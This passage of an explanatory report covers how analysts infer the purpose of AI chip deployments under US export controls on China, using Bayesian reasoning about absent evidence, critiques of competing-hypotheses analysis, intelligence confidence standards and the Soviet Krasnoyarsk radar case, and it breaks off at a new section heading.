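# Inferring the Intent Behind AI Chip Deployments, and What Evidence Would Verify It

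## What observers see and what they want to know

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, and the American company Nvidia is the leading maker. Officials, journalists and independent researchers have since tried to work out where these chips go, who controls them, what they compute and why. They seldom get to inspect the chips, so they infer the answers, especially the owner's intentions, from customs entries, satellite photographs, company filings, leaked invoices and sometimes unusual numbers in a published model.

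A dispute in November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, reported that six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. The group did not claim that anyone smuggled the chips or that the Chinese state directed the work. *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (The Vanguard, 2026) reports that, according to the group, the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies in the sources it reviewed.

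A company could have produced the same pattern by running smuggled servers in China or by renting time on chips in Malaysia or the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, published on 14 November, reported no law against renting Blackwell chips abroad, as far as its author could tell, and pointed to a recent deal between China's Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported an allegation from July that combines two of these routes. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and also of using others in Thailand. The weights cannot show which route a company used. They are also not evidence for or against state direction, since a private company would want the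 fastest chips on the market with or without a government plan.

### Five claims

An accusation such as "China is secretly training a military model on smuggled chips" bundles together claims that need separate proof:

- *Presence*: the chips are in a certain place.
- *Control*: a certain person, company or state commands them, and so decides what they run and for whom.
- *Use*: they are running a certain computation.
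- *Purpose*: whoever controls them has a certain aim in running it.
- *Coordination*: several deployments follow one hidden plan.

Suppose an inspector counts 800 Blackwell chips in a hall in southern Malaysia, which establishes that they are there. A Singaporean company owns the chips but has leased all of them to a firm in Shanghai, whose engineers log in from home, so the purchase invoice doesn't show who controls them. The inspector can see from the logs that the engineers are training a model to recognise objects in photographs. Such a model might sort parcels or identify warships, and the training run could look much the same in either case. Three more halls down the road also have Chinese tenants. Somebody in Beijing may have arranged this, but cheap land, available power and a common wish to stay outside the reach of American export rules would also bring four tenants to one district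 without any coordination.

Nor does the evidence always arrive in this order. The UnemploymentLabs analysis bears on use, and it leaves presence open.

### Chips, servers and data centres

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that these chips perform a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. They also depend on a specialised fast memory that is itself scarce. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, and Vera Rubin is the newest generation.

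Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. In the larger Blackwell systems, a single rack holds 72 chips. Some of these machines weigh several thousand pounds and are as big as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media (2026). Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August 2026 with smuggling 74 servers into China, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that machines of this size can't be smuggled. A data centre is the building that houses such machines and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

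The chips do two main kinds of AI work. In training, a developer makes or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months of computation on many chips at once. In inference, an operator runs the finished model to get answers, and can spread the work over many smaller installations.

Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. So do weather models, protein structure prediction and satellite image analysis, and an operator can move a server from one to another by loading different software, so you can't tell much about its purpose from the hardware. The same model of chip can serve uses that the US Commerce Department treats differently. Its newest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation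 among the department's concerns, but exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer.

### From chips to megawatts

Outsiders often know a site's electricity supply before they know anything about its chips, so they use the supply to estimate the number of chips. Published estimates of the power needed per chip differ. One common estimate is about 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, and another is about 10 MW for 10,000, or 1 kW per chip.

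The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Nvidia rates the H100 alone at up to 0.7 kW. An eight-chip server, with its processors, fans and network cards, can draw a little over 10 kW at full load, or almost 1.3 kW per chip. Switches, storage, cooling and electrical losses add perhaps another tenth to a third. But servers seldom run at their rated maximum, so 1 kW per chip is a fair figure for the average draw of the computing equipment. A figure of 1.3 kW is fair for the equipment at full load or for a whole efficient site on an ordinary day. A planner who must guarantee supply at peak demand would use 1.5 kW or more.

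A 100 MW site could hold roughly 65,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operator fills it. This estimate of capacity is weak evidence of how many chips have arrived, and weaker evidence of which ones. A B200 chip alone draws around 1 kW but does more than twice the work of an H100, so an operator who switches from H100s to B200s can raise a site's computing power by half or more without requesting more power from the utility.

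### Undisclosed and concealed

Few operators publish a list of their chips and customers. A deployment is *undisclosed* when its owner has not made it public, for whatever reason. It is *concealed* when someone deliberately hides it from a party entitled to know, or misdescribes it to that party.

Operators often have ordinary reasons not to disclose details of a deployment. A competitor who knows the number of chips can estimate how large a model the owner can train next. Landowners raise their price when they learn that a rich technology company wants their land, so buyers use subsidiaries with nondescript names. Details of the layout and power supply would help a thief or saboteur. Many customers also require confidentiality in their contracts, so the operator may not be free to say who rents the machines.

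None of this makes concealment rare or harmless. In the Texas smuggling case that GZERO Media recounts, the accused allegedly stripped Nvidia's labels from shipments bound for Hong Kong and China, which, if proved, would be a deception of customs officers. Whether withholding information counts as concealment depends on who asks for it and whether they have a right to it. An operator that refuses to give a reporter a chip count has concealed nothing, but it is in a different position if it refuses a regulator with legal power to demand the count. Governments keep expanding who is entitled to such information. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

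### What US rules allow, as of early December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to China, which it treats as including Hong Kong. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

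Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse such licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That limit admits AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, but excludes Nvidia's B200, at 36,000. Sellers must have each shipment tested independently in the United States and may send China no more than half the quantity they ship to American customers for domestic use. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and that BIS still presumes denial when the same chip is sent on from a third country.

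Licences did not produce much trade. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, although several large Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may therefore be legal. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* confirmed that Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, so a Blackwell chip on the mainland is much harder to explain innocently.

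BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the chips were going. But its 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, where a foreign data centre keeps the chips and sells computing time to such a company. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of American AI chips, in good part to serve Chinese tenants.

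The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets this business. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that chips are destined for a data centre outside the United States that gives or will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule traces ownership to the ultimate parent and counts digitally linked sites as one.

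| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million | Direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | H200: case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Barred |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Barred |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 | Barred |

The National Law Review calculated the performance figures and unit counts. At 1 to 1.3 kW per chip, 758 H100s need less than 1 MW. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 MW. The threshold now falls at installations that could fit on part of one floor.

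"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers. If the data centre declines or cannot supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption applies whether or not the data centre is hiding anything.

An operator also needs a licence if it later turns over chips already installed to a Chinese tenant above the threshold. Operators that were serving such tenants before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. Separately, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the seller files reports. China's commerce ministry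 promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The legality of the older rentals is disputed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 control already covered those in which a Chinese company was the main user of the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them. For the six models, even a signed rental contract from the spring of 2026 would therefore not settle whether the rental was lawful.

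Congress may change chip export policy again. Maggie Eastland reported in December that negotiators had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a location or inventory check on exported chips.

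### Who is looking

The operator of a data centre has the closest view of a deployment. It knows which account rents which machines and how much power they draw, though a tenant can conceal its identity by renting through a reseller. Chip and server makers have the next closest view, through sales records and serial numbers. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia also makes buyers of high-end servers certify where and how they use them and accept in-person inspections. Local sales staff, whose income depends on sales, often carry out these inspections, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case showed inspectors dummy servers. Huang (2026) gives Nvidia's position in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, saying he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed,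 a Singaporean customer that Washington has since blacklisted, was sending chips to China.

BIS receives licence applications and can demand the files behind them. Prosecutors can seize phones and invoices where American law applies, which does not include China. Host governments control their own customs posts and electricity grids, and Beijing decides which chips may enter the mainland. The Chinese government, which is the one most often under suspicion, therefore has some of the best records.

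Journalists rely on insiders, court papers and public documents, including notices in which Chinese universities and institutes record buying restricted chips. Independent researchers mostly use trade statistics, satellite images and published models, which anyone can download or buy. The UnemploymentLabs method works only when a developer releases its model's weights, so researchers cannot use it on models that a laboratory keeps private, as a military one presumably would.

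## Reasoning from missing information

Evidence about a data centre usually fits more than one explanation. A satellite photograph shows a large building far from any town, or an owner declines to say how many chips it has, and observers disagree about how much to read into it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which such evidence should change an estimate. In its odds form the rule is:

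posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds come from the *base rate*, which is how common the thing is in the relevant population before anyone considers particular evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

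### A data centre in the desert

Suppose a large data centre stands in a desert, 200 kilometres from the nearest city. Its owner has told the authorities that it is a cloud business, and an analyst wonders whether it has a concealed purpose, such as weapons research. If 2% of data centres of this size have a concealed purpose, the prior odds are 1 to 49. If 30% of concealed-purpose sites are in remote places, against 15% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. The remote location then raises the odds to 2 to 49, and the probability from 2% to about 3.9%.

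In an example with 1,000 data centres, 20 have a concealed purpose, and 6 of those (30%) are remote. The other 980 are ordinary, and 147 of those (15%) are remote. So 6 of the 153 remote sites, or 3.9%, have a concealed purpose. An analyst who compares only the 30% with the 15% ignores how many ordinary data centres there are.

The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 49 to bring the analyst to even odds. Six independent clues with a ratio of 2 each would be enough, since their ratios multiply to 64 and raise the probability to 57%.

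Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. Ordinary operators have reasons to build in the desert, since land is cheap, there is plenty of sun for solar panels, and few neighbours object to the noise. An operator with something to hide might also prefer a less conspicuous place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalent chips under the sea, and finds that hands-on maintenance would be the main obstacle. According to the paper, disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than going underwater or underground, because the equipment can come in ordinary shipments and nobody notices the staff. If operators with a concealed purpose think this way, remote sites may be half as common among them as among ordinary operators. The ratio is then 0.5, and the desert location lowers the probability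 to 1%.

The 2% is an invented figure, because nobody has a count of concealed sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. That number is out of date, but it gives a sense of scale, since 2% of 500 would be ten concealed sites. An analyst who believes there is only one should start from 0.2%, which the desert location would raise to 0.4%. If the owner is a defence contractor, the relevant base rate is instead the share of defence contractors' data centres that do military work, which is presumably much higher.

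A chip's absence from public catalogues is weak evidence of a concealed purpose, for similar reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so most chips are outside its catalogue. Suppose that 2% of all chips serve a concealed purpose and that the catalogue contains none of them. A chip's absence from the catalogue would then raise the probability that it serves such a purpose only from 2% to 2.4% (2 in 85).

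### When a fruitless search counts

Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that when a proper search finds nothing, that is evidence of absence. If a hidden site makes a discovery more likely, it also makes finding nothing less likely, so finding nothing should lower the estimated probability that the site exists. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false whenever someone has searched properly. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the saying in 2002 about Iraq's weapons programmes.

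Let *d* be the chance that the search would have found a hidden site if there was one. If the site exists, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *d*. If it doesn't exist, and the method gives no false alarms, the chance of finding nothing is 1. The likelihood ratio of a fruitless search, for a site existing versus not existing, is therefore 1 − *d*.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that a province contains a hidden data centre. A search that had a 70% chance of detecting the centre if it existed finds nothing. The odds fall to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the odds would fall to 0.225, and the probability would still be about 18%.

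| Chance that the search would have found the site | Probability after finding nothing (from 20%) |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody searched) | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 95% | 1% |

The first row covers a common abuse of the phrase "no evidence." A spokesman who says there is no evidence of military work at a site may only mean that nobody has looked.

Real searches also produce false alarms. If the method wrongly flags an ordinary province 5% of the time, the ratio for finding nothing is 0.3 / 0.95, and the analyst's final estimate is 7.3% instead of 7.0%. False alarms matter much more when a search finds something, especially a search that covers many chips.

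The value of *d* depends heavily on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing earlier work, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and warn that satellites might miss smaller sites. They also expect insiders and public documents to help less with small sites, because these employ fewer people and attract less attention. A fruitless satellite search might come close to ruling out an undisguised 100 MW site, but it would hardly change the estimate for a room of 758 H100s, the number that now passes the threshold of the US remote access rule. A report that a search found no hidden data centre therefore means little unless it states what size of site the search could have found.

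### Suspicion that no evidence can reduce

In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified to a congressional hearing about the loyalty of Japanese Americans. Sabotage would have counted against them, but when somebody pointed out that they had committed none, Warren took that as an ominous sign too and said he believed the country was "being lulled into a false sense of security".

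The LessWrong essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the Bayesian reply. The absence of sabotage was compatible with Warren's theory, since an organised group might wait before striking, but it was even more probable if there were no saboteurs. If such a group had a 90% chance of committing no sabotage until then, against 100% for people with no plans, the likelihood ratio was 0.9 and the estimated probability that the group existed should have gone down slightly.

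Suspicion of data centres can take the same form. If inspectors find a locked room, a suspicious observer concludes that the operator is hiding something in it. If they find nothing, the observer concludes that the operator moved the chips before the inspection. This observer becomes more suspicious whatever the inspectors find, which probability theory does not allow. The probabilities of the possible results must add up to 1 under any hypothesis, so if concealment makes finding something more probable than innocence does, it must make finding nothing less probable. If the observer stretches the concealment theory until it gives every result the same probability as innocence does, every likelihood ratio is 1 and no result can support the theory.

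An analyst can check for this mistake numerically, because the prior must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. The search described earlier has a 70% chance of finding a hidden site and a 5% chance of a false alarm. From a prior of 20%, a find raises the probability of a hidden site to 78% and an empty search lowers it to 7.3%. The analyst should expect a find 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05), so the weighted average is 18% of 78% plus 82% of 7.3%, which is 20%. An analyst who would raise the estimate after either result has the wrong prior.

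It is reasonable to expect deception from some operators, and the estimate should account for this. Usually, the possibility of deception makes a search that finds nothing less informative. Stephens gives the example of a cabin surrounded by snow. A lack of bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but if a friend in the cabin always covers up any tracks, their absence isn't evidence either way.

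Analysts usually aren't sure whether a hidden site would be disguised well enough to defeat their search completely. Suppose half of all hidden sites would be, and the search finds 90% of the others. The search then finds 45% of hidden sites overall, so an empty result lowers the estimated chance that a hidden site exists from 20% to 12%. Nearly all of that 12% is the chance of a well-disguised site, so the analyst has good reason to try a different kind of search next, even though a hidden site is less likely than before.

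Signs of deception can be stronger evidence than missing information. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case showed inspectors dummy servers. Suppose one in 1,000 honest operators would do this, compared with one in ten operators with a concealed purpose. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises the estimate from 2% to 67%. But this calculation leaves out a third possibility, such as a private company training a shopping assistant on diverted chips. That company has just as much reason to fool the inspector, so dummy servers are much better evidence of diversion than of a weapons programme.

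A missing record can also point towards concealment if honest operators nearly always have one. Suppose a regulator with legal power to demand maintenance logs does so, and 95% of honest operators can produce them but only 50% of those concealing something can. Failure to produce the logs then has a likelihood ratio of 10 (50% against 5%), which raises a 2% estimated probability of concealment to 17%. If the same operator refuses a reporter's request, the ratio is close to 1, because most operators refuse reporters.

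### Several reports from one source

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so a few moderate clues can make a strong case. Suppose three newspapers report that the army runs the desert data centre, each with its own witness, and each report is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Together the reports have a ratio of 125, which raises a prior probability of 2% to 72%. But if all three newspapers have seen the same leaked memo, the second and third reports add almost nothing, because once the memo is in circulation they are likely to appear whether or not it is genuine. The combined ratio then stays near 5, and the probability rises only to about 9%.

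In general, the ratio for a second report is the probability of that report, given the first, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. The ratio is about 1 when a newspaper just repeats a rival's story, and somewhere between 1 and 5 when it calls its own contact before printing.

The dispute over the six Chinese models shows how several reports can rest on one source. The Vanguard, Tom's Hardware and Outlook India all covered it in November 2026, but all three relied on a single technical analysis by UnemploymentLabs. The results for the six models are not fully independent either, since a flaw in the group's method could make all six wrong. Repetition in academic papers can mislead in the same way. The figure of 500 data centres above 10 MW comes from a single 2023 estimate, and it would be no more reliable if twenty papers repeated it.

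Shared sources are often harder to spot than this. Two intelligence agencies may buy photographs from the same satellite company, or interview the same former employee and give that person different code names. If one mistake could have made all the reports wrong, it helps to count them as one report until someone has ruled that mistake out.

### Similar conduct and coordination

Claims of coordination often rest on the same kind of double counting. In the Malaysian example, an observer might take the four Chinese tenants in one district as four separate signs of a plan. But a district that attracts one of them is likely to attract others with the same needs, even without a plan. Suppose such a cluster would appear 60% of the time without a plan and 80% of the time with one. Seeing the cluster would then raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a plan from 5% to 6.6%.

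Subsidies work the same way. If a province offers cut-price electricity to every AI company, it will get a row of similar buildings with similar opening dates. The government has openly influenced where the companies build, but each company has made its own decision. Customers of the same server maker will also install the same machines in the same month because that is when the maker shipped them.

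American antitrust courts have a lot of experience with this problem. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from behaving alike. Companies that raise prices at the same time may have agreed to do so, or each may have been responding to what the others did. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", additional facts that make independent action a poor explanation. One plus factor is that a company did something that would have been against its own interest unless it could count on the others to do the same.

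The US Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) is the leading case on how much a plaintiff must allege. Telephone and internet subscribers sued four regional telephone companies that, they said, controlled at least 90% of local service in 48 states. All four allegedly gave new competitors poor connections and overcharged them, and all four stayed out of one another's territories. The subscribers also quoted the head of one company as saying that competing in another's territory could make money quickly, but that this didn't make it right.

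The trial court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers. The Second Circuit revived it, and the Supreme Court dismissed it again. The Supreme Court held that a complaint needs enough facts to suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct is as consistent with ordinary business strategy as with conspiracy. Both sides agreed that it would be enough, for example, if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. Plaintiffs can meet this standard. The Second Circuit (2010) later allowed a complaint about online music prices to go ahead because it contained enough facts.

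Data centres could show several plus factors. Four tenants might all pay well above the market rate to be in a district that has no advantage for any of them. They might all change supplier in the same week, before any new rule or product could explain it. One office might approve all four leases, or the halls might exchange large amounts of data although the tenants are supposed to be rivals.

The comparison with antitrust has limits. *Twombly* is about whether a plaintiff may put defendants through expensive disclosure of their files, and the Court did not find that the telephone companies had acted independently. An intelligence analyst can neither demand files nor dismiss the case, so has to report that coordination is possible and estimate its probability. A state can also coordinate companies without any agreement among them, by giving each a separate order.

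### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to turn good reasoning about rival explanations into a routine. The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer set out in a book. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gives eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently.
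2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each, including things you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete items that fit all of them equally well.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The most likely is the one with the least evidence against it.
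6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show that the judgement needs to change.

Much of this is sensible. Step 4 would remove the desert location from the matrix if it fits every hypothesis equally well. But step 5 is flawed because it has no place for base rates and ignores how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It also favours any theory that includes competent deception, because little evidence would contradict such a theory. Heuer rightly tells analysts not to reject deception merely because they have seen no sign of it, but if they then count inconsistencies, they can end up concluding that there is deception without any evidence for it.

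In this invented case, the desert data centre advertises for customer-support staff, and its customs papers describe the servers as farm machinery. The percentages under each piece of evidence give the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Adverts | False papers | Inconsistent items under ACH | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud business | 90% | 60% | 1% | 1 (papers) | 75% |
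| Private developer using diverted chips | 8% | 5% | 30% | 1 (adverts) | 17% |
| Concealed military programme | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0 | 8% |

If an analyst reasons that the army would place the adverts as cover, they mark the adverts as consistent with a military programme. No evidence then counts against that hypothesis, so it ranks first. Bayes' rule gives the same evidence less weight, because few data centres are military and few military programmes would bother with adverts. It ranks the hypothesis last, though at four times its prior probability.

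The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Researchers did not test it much until later, and the results have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report the most informative test in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly chose half of them to receive a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe.

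By Bayes' rule, the best answer was the tribe with 30% of the population, which had a 46% probability. The largest tribe was second at 31%. Of the 25 trained analysts, 9 chose correctly (36%), as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
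| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

So the training improved some habits but may have weakened the one that helped most on this task. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires, and most of the others added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as beginners practise it after a short course. The task also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be its main value for data centres. In reply to a broader version of this objection, Dhami and colleagues say that real problems are messier, and that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy task should do better on a hard one.

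*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts had assigned to the tribes. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate and also less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more. Earlier experiments were smaller. In one with 24 participants, reviewed by Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis, but only among people with no analytic experience.

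An analyst can keep the ACH matrix, which helps to list rival explanations and find the evidence the conclusion depends on, but change how it is scored. Each cell should hold a rough probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and one row should hold the base rates. Items from the same source should share a row.

### Probability and confidence

After all this the analyst has to report an estimate, and readers need to know how solid it is as well as how high. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is called, gives analysts a fixed set of terms for probability:

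| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability. It depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the topic. You can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give a 50% chance that a certain building contains Blackwell chips because you know almost nothing about it. Your confidence in that estimate should be low, since one good photograph could change it completely.

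The two searches with a 20% prior show why readers need both. They ended at 7% and 18%, and the directive's term for either result is "very unlikely". The 7% estimate follows a search that would probably have found the site, while the 18% estimate follows one that would probably have missed it and so barely differs from the analyst's original guess. A reader who gets only the words "very unlikely" can't tell the two apart.

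An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the site is likely military" could leave a reader thinking that the site is almost certainly military. A report should instead say that the site is likely military and describe the quality of the sources in a separate sentence. Under the directive, analysts should also separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and name developments that would change the judgement. Assessing alternatives is particularly important, according to the directive, when an improbable event would have a large impact, which is a reason to keep watching the desert site even at a probability of 3.9%.

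The rule about sentences addresses a problem described in a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers: senior officials were confused by assessments that combined probability with confidence. The paper also compared versions of the guidance on confidence levels. All of them put the most emphasis on the quality of the sources, but only some took account of the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies could therefore look at the same photographs of a data centre, agree on the probability, and report different levels of confidence.

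## Four past cases of judging a facility's purpose

Governments have long tried to work out what closed facilities are for, and later evidence has sometimes shown how accurate their judgments were. Four of the best-documented cases are a Soviet radar, Iraq's nuclear programme, a North Korean tunnel complex and a Syrian reactor. American intelligence agencies led the assessment in all four.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

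In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's nuclear missiles, required new radars for early warning of a missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptor missiles, as part of the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, put the site about 600 miles inside the Soviet border. The antenna faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

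American officials concluded that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. But its design was essentially the same as that of radars the Soviets themselves called early-warning radars, and its location closed the last gap in their coverage.

American officials disagreed about the radar's purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported in 1985 that it could act as "battle manager" for a network of interceptors. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), CIA officials thought it could give early warning, while the Pentagon stressed that it might be part of a future nationwide defence. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* mentions a report that ruled out early warning. Either use would have broken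 the treaty at that location, so officials could agree that there was a breach despite this disagreement.

Soviet officials knew the radar breached the treaty. George Washington University has published an internal note from December 1986 in which Vitaly Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans were disputing the numerous explanations they had received about space. Moscow kept to those explanations in public until October 1989, six years after the radar's discovery, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded the breach.

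The radar turned out to be for early warning. Soviet planners had chosen the inland site largely because building there was cheaper than in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed the radar. The Americans were right that the Soviets had broken the treaty and lied about it, but those who saw the radar as the start of a nationwide missile defence were wrong.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

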